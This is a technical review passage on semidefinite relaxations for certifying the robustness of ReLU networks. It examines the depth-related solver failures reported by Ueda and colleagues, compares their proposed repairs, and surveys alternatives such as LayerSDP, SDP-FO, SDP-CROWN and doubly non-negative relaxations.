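The depth experiments can't distinguish a missing interior from a very thin one. If the MNIST values kept falling by a factor of 18 for every two layers, λ would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers. The average result there was −4.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since the true value can't be negative, the average error was at least twice the expected value. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives an expected value of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and an average error of at least 2.57 × 10⁻¹⁰.

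The construction above proves that the relaxations in the runs without hidden-layer bounds have an interior, unless the preprocessing deleted a whole layer. The solver still returned negative averages for these runs at 12 and 16 layers. So at these depths, the test produces negative or near-zero results even when an interior exists.

512-bit arithmetic carries about 154 decimal digits, so rounding can't explain errors of this size. The solver may have stopped early, but the paper doesn't give the solver's tolerance. Without the ReLU equation, the solver returned averages as small as 6.38 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the equation itself seems to make the calculation inaccurate.

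The drop in the share of solved instances is not good evidence for a missing interior either. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the solver failed because strict feasibility was lost, but the solver was run on the test problem, which has an interior at every depth. With the network's values at any input and λ = −1, X = P + I is positive definite. The dual of the test problem has no interior at any depth, because Ueda and colleagues put the test in standard form by writing λ as the difference of two non-negative variables, and the two matching dual constraints together force one quantity to equal 1. The solver still solved almost every instance up to eight layers, so something else must have changed at ten.

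The difference between a very thin interior and none can matter little to a practical verifier. The relaxation without the ReLU equation allows every P that the full relaxation allows, so its λ is an upper limit on the full one. At 16 layers, this puts the full λ at no more than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ on average. Double precision carries about 16 digits, so a solver using it could hardly distinguish such an interior from none. Ueda and colleagues may well be right that deep networks give relaxations too close to the boundary for reliable calculation. But λ also depends on the units. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, but multiplies the neuron's diagonal entry in P by 10,000. Such rescaling can change how thin an existing interior appears, but can't create an interior where there is none.

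### Failures that have other causes

A verifier can also fail because the solver takes too long or finishes with a bound too loose to prove anything. In July 2026, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues tested several semidefinite verifiers on nine-layer digit classifiers in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, after removing the inactive neurons they had identified. They used MOSEK, the solver that Ueda and colleagues had rejected.

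The layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues proved 41 of 96 images robust on a network with 100 neurons per layer, and 56 of 100 on one with 200, taking about 9 and 15 minutes per image respectively. The original relaxation, which keeps one large matrix, took almost two hours per image on the smaller network and more than 13 hours on the larger one. Boyer and colleagues ran the original relaxation on only 30 images per network and report no certification rate for it. They attribute the difficulty with deep networks to computing time and to relaxations that become looser with depth, and do not mention strict feasibility.

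These results show that nine layers don't always prevent semidefinite verification. They don't prove that the relaxations had an interior, because a solver can find a valid bound without one. The smaller network is the same size as the nine-layer one for which Ueda and colleagues found λ = −1.80 × 10⁻⁴, but Boyer and colleagues trained their own version.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, also treat loose relaxations and long computation times as the main obstacles. They tighten the relaxation by requiring products of certain non-negative quantities to be non-negative. To avoid the cubic scaling of interior-point methods, they search only among matrices of rank two. These matrices lie on the boundary whenever P has more than two rows, so the search needs no interior point. On 100 small ReLU networks, the bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. The method still needs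 suitable dual multipliers to prove that a bound is valid, and finding them is a separate optimisation problem.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have counted the missed inactive neurons in these networks and compared the count with λ. An exact count should be possible, since the 16-layer networks have only 320 hidden neurons and a mixed-integer solver can test each one. Greater depth would make the search harder, but it seems feasible for networks with eight or ten layers of 20 neurons.

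After counting the missed neurons, one could delete them and run the test again. A rise in λ would not show that they caused the decline, because removing any row and column of P can only raise its smallest eigenvalue or leave it unchanged. The solver's multipliers would be more informative. At the optimum, they form a positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal sums to 1, and large diagonal entries mark the neurons and inequalities that keep λ low. If inactive neurons cause the decline, the missed neurons' entries should make up most of that sum.

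An explicit positive definite P that satisfies the constraints in exact arithmetic proves that the feasible set has an interior, and a nonzero matrix E of the kind used in facial reduction proves that it has none. A small λ from a solver that has not converged does not prove either. For combinatorial problems, *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations* (2026) records Slater's condition as satisfied only when the solver certifies that no such E exists, and as unverified otherwise.

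No one appears to have replicated the depth experiments or published a reply to them, and Ueda and colleagues' paper seems to be available only as a preprint from June 2025. The more recent solver tests in *A One-Factorization Predictor-Corrector Long-Step Arc-Search Method and a Curvature-Amplified Variant* (2026) include 36 verification problems, but each uses a network with a single hidden layer as wide as its input, so they don't test the effect of depth.

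## Which repairs restore solvability, and what do they cost in tightness?

Whatever the cause, solvers fail on deep semidefinite relaxations. Ueda and colleagues deleted every neuron with u = 0, then tried each of five changes to the original relaxation. Two of them let the solver finish on much deeper networks, but both loosen the bound. Nobody has measured how much they loosen it on the networks where this matters most.

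### Five changes to the relaxation

**ε-SDP** puts a tolerance on the ReLU equation. The average of y(y − z) may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, with ε = 0.01 in the tests. The earlier limit on a neuron's output becomes

average y ≤ ½(average z + √(average z² + 4ε)).

If z is always 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation now allows outputs up to √ε = 0.1. If z is always −1, it allows outputs only up to about 0.01. The tolerance therefore loosens the bound most for neurons close to switching on, and the error carries into the next layer's input.

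**LeakySDP** borrows from the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. The relaxation requires y ≥ αz instead of y ≥ 0, and requires the average of y(y − z) to be at most zero instead of exactly zero. With α = 0.01, a neuron with z = −3 may output anything from −0.03 to 0. The upper limit on y stays the same, because its derivation needs only the inequality. (The paper's text places the extra region at positive inputs, but its constraints put it at negative ones.)

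**D-Scale** divides each neuron's value by its upper limit u and adjusts the constraints to match, so the exact bound does not change. A missed inactive neuron with outputs between 0 and 0.01 then ranges from 0 to 1. But an active neuron that ranges from 5 to 5.001 ends up between 0.9998 and 1, which is still almost constant. Subtracting the middle of the range before rescaling would fix this, but D-Scale does not do so.

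**W-Scale** rescales the network itself. For each layer, it finds the neuron whose incoming weights and bias form the shortest vector, and divides all the layer's weights and biases by that vector's length. It then multiplies the output layer by the product of these lengths. Ueda and colleagues state that this leaves the network's output unchanged, but the printed formula does so only if the biases are zero. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, and the network computes y = max(0, x/2) and q = max(0, y − 0.75). The second neuron is inactive because y is at most 0.5. The lengths are 0.5 and 1.25, so the formula gives y′ = x and q′ = max(0, 0.8y′ − 0.6). At x = 1, q′ is 0.2, so the neuron is no longer inactive. Preserving the output requires dividing each hidden-layer bias by the product of all the lengths up to and including its own layer, and leaving the output bias unchanged. The paper doesn't show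 whether the program used the printed formula or the correct one.

**B-Remove** drops the limits l and u on every hidden neuron from the semidefinite program and keeps only the limits on the inputs. The verifier still uses the layer bounds beforehand to decide which neurons to delete.

### How many problems the solver finished

Ueda and colleagues tested the five changes on digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer and full 28 × 28 images. They trained five networks at each of seven depths and used ten images, for 50 problems per depth and 350 in all. The solver used ordinary double precision. They compared the changes with the original relaxation, which they call SDP-IP, and with LayerSDP, the layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues. Every method solved every problem at two and four layers.

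| Layers | SDP-IP | LayerSDP | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale | B-Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Unsolved, of 350 | 144 | 158 | 49 | 158 | 152 | 152 | 17 |

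According to the abstract, the new methods solve 88% of the problems existing methods could not, "accounting for 41% of the total". The 41% is the share SDP-IP failed to solve, 144 of 350. B-Remove solved 127 of those 144 (88%), or 36% of all the problems. ε-SDP solved 95 of the 144 (66%).

The other three changes did slightly worse than SDP-IP. This is surprising for the two scaling methods, since a correct rescaling gives an equivalent problem that should be easier for the solver. The scales may have been poorly chosen, or poor scaling may not be the cause of the solver's difficulty.

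"Solved" here means that the solver brought the gap between the original problem and its dual below 10⁻⁶. The solver can do this on a very loose relaxation and still return a negative bound on the margin, which does not prove robustness. The paper does not report how many robustness proofs any method produced. Each problem also covers only one randomly chosen rival label, so even a positive bound would not prove an image robust.

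The success of B-Remove is also hard to explain by a thicker interior alone. It solved every problem at 12 layers, while SDP-IP already missed one at eight. In the earlier tests on 5 × 5 images, dropping the hidden-layer bounds raised λ, the largest possible smallest eigenvalue, by a factor of about 4.4 at eight layers. In the full relaxation, λ fell by about that factor with each extra layer, so B-Remove should gain about one layer if solvability depended only on λ. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and image sizes. But the eigenvalue test also gave a negative average at 12 layers for the relaxation without hidden-layer bounds, so a bad result on that test does not mean that a solver will fail. The 17 problems that B-Remove left unsolved at 16 layers probably have an interior too, because the construction in the previous section gives this relaxation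 one at any depth.

### What dropping the layer bounds costs

Ueda and colleagues measured the loss of tightness by comparing each method's optimal value with LayerSDP's. ε-SDP lost the most, while LeakySDP and B-Remove lost little. They conclude that the layer bounds hardly tighten the relaxation and make it harder to solve.

But they averaged only over problems on which every method converged. LayerSDP solved one problem at ten layers and none at 12 or 16, so the comparison covers at most one ten-layer problem and nothing deeper. Networks with ten or more layers are the ones for which a verifier would need B-Remove. Looseness tends to build up from layer to layer, so a small loss of tightness at up to eight layers is weak evidence of a small loss at 12.

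They also argue that the ReLU constraints do not need limits on hidden neurons. The relaxation does remain valid without them, but it may be looser. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is the input itself, which ranges from −4 to 1 and averages −1.5. Without limits on the output, the average of y can reach ½(−1.5 + √8.5) ≈ 0.71. With the limits 0 and 1, it can reach only 0.5, the same as in the triangle relaxation. If the input instead ranges from −1 to 4 and averages 1.5, the average of y can reach about 2.21 with or without the output limits, compared with 2 in the triangle relaxation. So for this kind of neuron, the limits help only when the input range extends further below zero than above it.

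The bounds loosen most for missed inactive neurons. For the earlier neuron z = x − 2, dropping the stated limit u = 0.01 raises the largest y from about 0.0025 to 1/8.

### Earlier work added constraints

Before 2025, researchers mostly tried to improve semidefinite verifiers by adding constraints. LayerSDP keeps the layer bounds and adds the upper side of each neuron's triangle. Batten and colleagues proved that the resulting relaxation is at least as tight as both the original semidefinite relaxation and the triangle relaxation. The table shows the share of images each method proved robust on their digit classifiers. The first column gives the number of hidden layers and the neurons in each. The second gives the share of images that an attack failed to break, which no verifier can exceed. The fourth gives the better result from two stronger linear methods, kPoly and OptC2V, as previously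 published.

| Network | Not broken by attack | Triangles | Stronger linear methods | LayerSDP | LayerSDP, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 91% | 21% | 44.1% | 75% | 9 min |
| 9 × 100 | 86% | 18% | 38.4% | 35% | 8 min |
| 6 × 200 | 96% | 30% | 60.1% | 92% | 36 min |
| 9 × 200 | 91% | 27% | 52.8% | 42% | 31 min |

LayerSDP was far ahead at six layers but no longer ahead at nine. On another network, trained adversarially, it proved 91% of images robust at a radius of 0.1, compared with 82% for the original relaxation and 65% for the triangle relaxation.

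*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng, 2022) multiplies pairs of known linear inequalities to get new constraints on the entries of P, and adds these a few at a time. The share of cases proved robust rose from 35% to 70% on networks of about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000. The baseline was probably LayerSDP, since the 35% matches its result on the nine-layer network above.

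These gains suggest that extra constraints can help. They are compatible with the solver failures because a solver can have a proof long before the gap falls below 10⁻⁶, and because the networks and solvers were different. Ueda and colleagues reasonably warn that a constraint that helps on a shallow network may cause trouble on a deep one. They recommend testing new constraints on at least ten layers, and ideally more than 20, though their own tests stop at 16.

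### Keeping some of the tightness

Instead of dropping all the layer bounds, a verifier could drop just the quadratic limits, which cap the averages of both y and y², and keep the triangle's upper side, which caps only the average of y. For z = x − 2 with computed pre-activation limits of −3 and 0.01, the triangle's upper side keeps y below about 0.0067. The entries x = 0, X = 0.9, y = 0.001, C = 0.202 and Y = 0.2 satisfy all the remaining constraints and give P a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.15. If the quadratic limit were kept, the smallest eigenvalue could be at most 0.000025.

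This loses some tightness in the next layer, because the relaxation no longer forces y to be close to zero. The gap between y ≥ 0 and the triangle's upper side also stays narrow. Ueda and colleagues' test includes that gap, so λ there would be at most about 0.003, although this limit shrinks in proportion to u, not u². They did not test the combination.

Deletion is better still because it does not loosen the bound, but it works only for neurons proved inactive. Stronger bounding methods prove more neurons inactive. They can also make the semidefinite program harder to solve if the verifier states all the improved limits in it, because an inactive neuron that they miss, now with a smaller u, leaves the feasible set with a thinner interior. It therefore makes sense to compute the best limits possible, delete every neuron they prove inactive, and state the remaining limits only where they tighten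 the bound enough to justify the added numerical difficulty.

Ueda and colleagues leave a neural-network-specific version of facial reduction to future research. If most deep relaxations have a very thin but nonempty interior, exact facial reduction would have nothing to remove.

### First-order methods

Interior-point solvers have to keep P positive definite, but first-order methods, which use only gradients, do not. Each of their steps also takes much less time and memory. SDP-FO, which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020, uses gradients to improve the dual multipliers. Its bounds stay valid even when no positive definite P is feasible, but progress may be slow if the multipliers must keep growing to approach the best bound.

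Batten and colleagues reran SDP-FO with mixed results. On the adversarially trained network, it proved 84% of images robust in about 14 minutes each, while the original relaxation proved 82% in 66 minutes each. On a network trained with a semidefinite bound, it proved 64% in less than three minutes each, while the original relaxation proved 80% in almost five hours each. On the four deep networks in the table above, it proved nothing before reaching its iteration limit. These failures may be due more to tuning than to depth, because Batten and colleagues found the method very sensitive to its settings and their figures are slightly below the published ones.

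Ueda and colleagues avoided first-order methods because these methods use heuristic stopping rules and cannot guarantee an optimal solution. A result from such a solver could not establish whether a relaxation has an interior. They also expect a missing interior to cause more trouble for first-order methods than for interior-point methods, but they did not test this.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues published in June 2025, uses semidefinite relaxation to derive a better formula for bound propagation, so the verifier needs no semidefinite solver. The method applies to a ball of inputs within Euclidean distance ρ of a given point. Ordinary bound propagation first encloses this ball in a box, whose corners are ρ√n from the centre for n inputs.

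Consider f = −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the unit disc centered at (0, 0). Both methods use a lower bound of the form −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − h. Bound propagation needs h = 1 for the bound to hold over the whole box [−1, 1]² that encloses the disc. SDP-CROWN takes the square root of the sum of the two neurons' squared errors, which gives h = √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71. The minimum of the SDP-CROWN bound over the disc is −1.41, which matches the true minimum of f, while bound propagation gives −1.71.

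In general, the formula has one extra multiplier per layer, and any positive values give a valid bound. Gradient descent can adjust these multipliers together with the slopes of α-CROWN. The method never builds the matrix P, so the underlying relaxation does not need to have an interior.

The table shows the share of 200 images that each method proved robust. The full semidefinite method uses low-rank matrices and was too slow for the two larger networks.

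| Network | Not broken by attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Full semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 32.5% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5% | 0% | 3% | 49.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 63.5% | – |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons. On the small digit network, the full semidefinite method verified far more images than SDP-CROWN but took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks so that their outputs change slowly with the input, and a simple method that multiplies one sensitivity limit per layer already verified 47.5% of images on ConvLarge. The results also provide little evidence about input boxes, since the gain comes from not having to enclose a ball in a box.

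### Doubly non-negative relaxations

A tighter relaxation splits each pre-activation z into two non-negative parts, y and s = y − z, whose product is zero. Products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so the relaxation can require every entry of P to be non-negative, as well as every eigenvalue. It also adds slack variables for the inequalities. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues derived this "doubly non-negative" relaxation from an exact but intractable one in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022).

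On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the new relaxation was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than those of the earlier relaxations. LayerSDP was sometimes exact, but the original semidefinite relaxation never was. Without the requirement that the entries be non-negative, the new relaxation's errors were at least 243 times the size of the true answer, too large to be useful.

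This relaxation has no interior for any network, even one without inactive neurons. It requires y − s = z to hold on average, along with the matching equation between squares. Together, these make the average of (y − s − z)² zero, so a fixed combination of the rows of P is always zero. Substituting s = y − z removes this problem, but the product constraints can still force an inactive neuron's row to zero, as y(1 − x) ≥ 0 did for z = x − 2. Brown and colleagues used a first-order solver, which can work without an interior, and got accurate bounds on these small networks.

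*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) makes the relaxation faster to solve by searching only among matrices of rank two. On networks with k hidden layers of k neurons each, the low-rank search's running time grew far more slowly than that of an interior-point solver, which ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons).

The low-rank search can stop at a local minimum, whose value may be above the relaxation's true minimum. Using this value as a lower bound could lead a verifier to "prove" a false property, so the verifier first needs dual multipliers that certify the solution as optimal. Because many of the non-negativity constraints hold with equality at once, several sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the solver may return a set that fails to certify it even when another set would.

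Zhang and colleagues therefore search the valid multipliers for a set whose certificate matrix has no negative eigenvalue. They slightly relax two of the conditions on the multipliers so that the search's feasible set has an interior, much as ε-SDP relaxes the ReLU equation. They found the relaxation's true minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. In 0.075% of cases, the bound matched the exact answer but the search ran out of time before certifying the solution.

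A completed search that finds no certificate proves the solution wrong only under a further condition, such as strict feasibility. The paired equations rule out strict feasibility, so a failed search may be inconclusive. The search also requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, which Zhang and colleagues did with an interior-point method. They suggest stopping at the first valid certificate, but the complete procedure does not yet scale as well as the low-rank search alone.

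### Semidefinite verifiers in 2026

For robustness over input boxes, semidefinite methods remain research tools for fairly small networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, relies on bound propagation instead. In June 2025, Chiu and colleagues judged semidefinite methods too slow for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and special hardware. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described branch and bound over linear relaxations as the default, with semidefinite relaxations as a middle ground between linear relaxations and exact integer programming.

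*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which one semidefinite verifier is exact, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. The argument also assumes that the set of optimal multipliers is bounded, which can fail when the relaxation has no interior. So far, the semidefinite approach has worked on large networks only in SDP-CROWN, where researchers solved most of the dual problem by hand so the program evaluates a formula.
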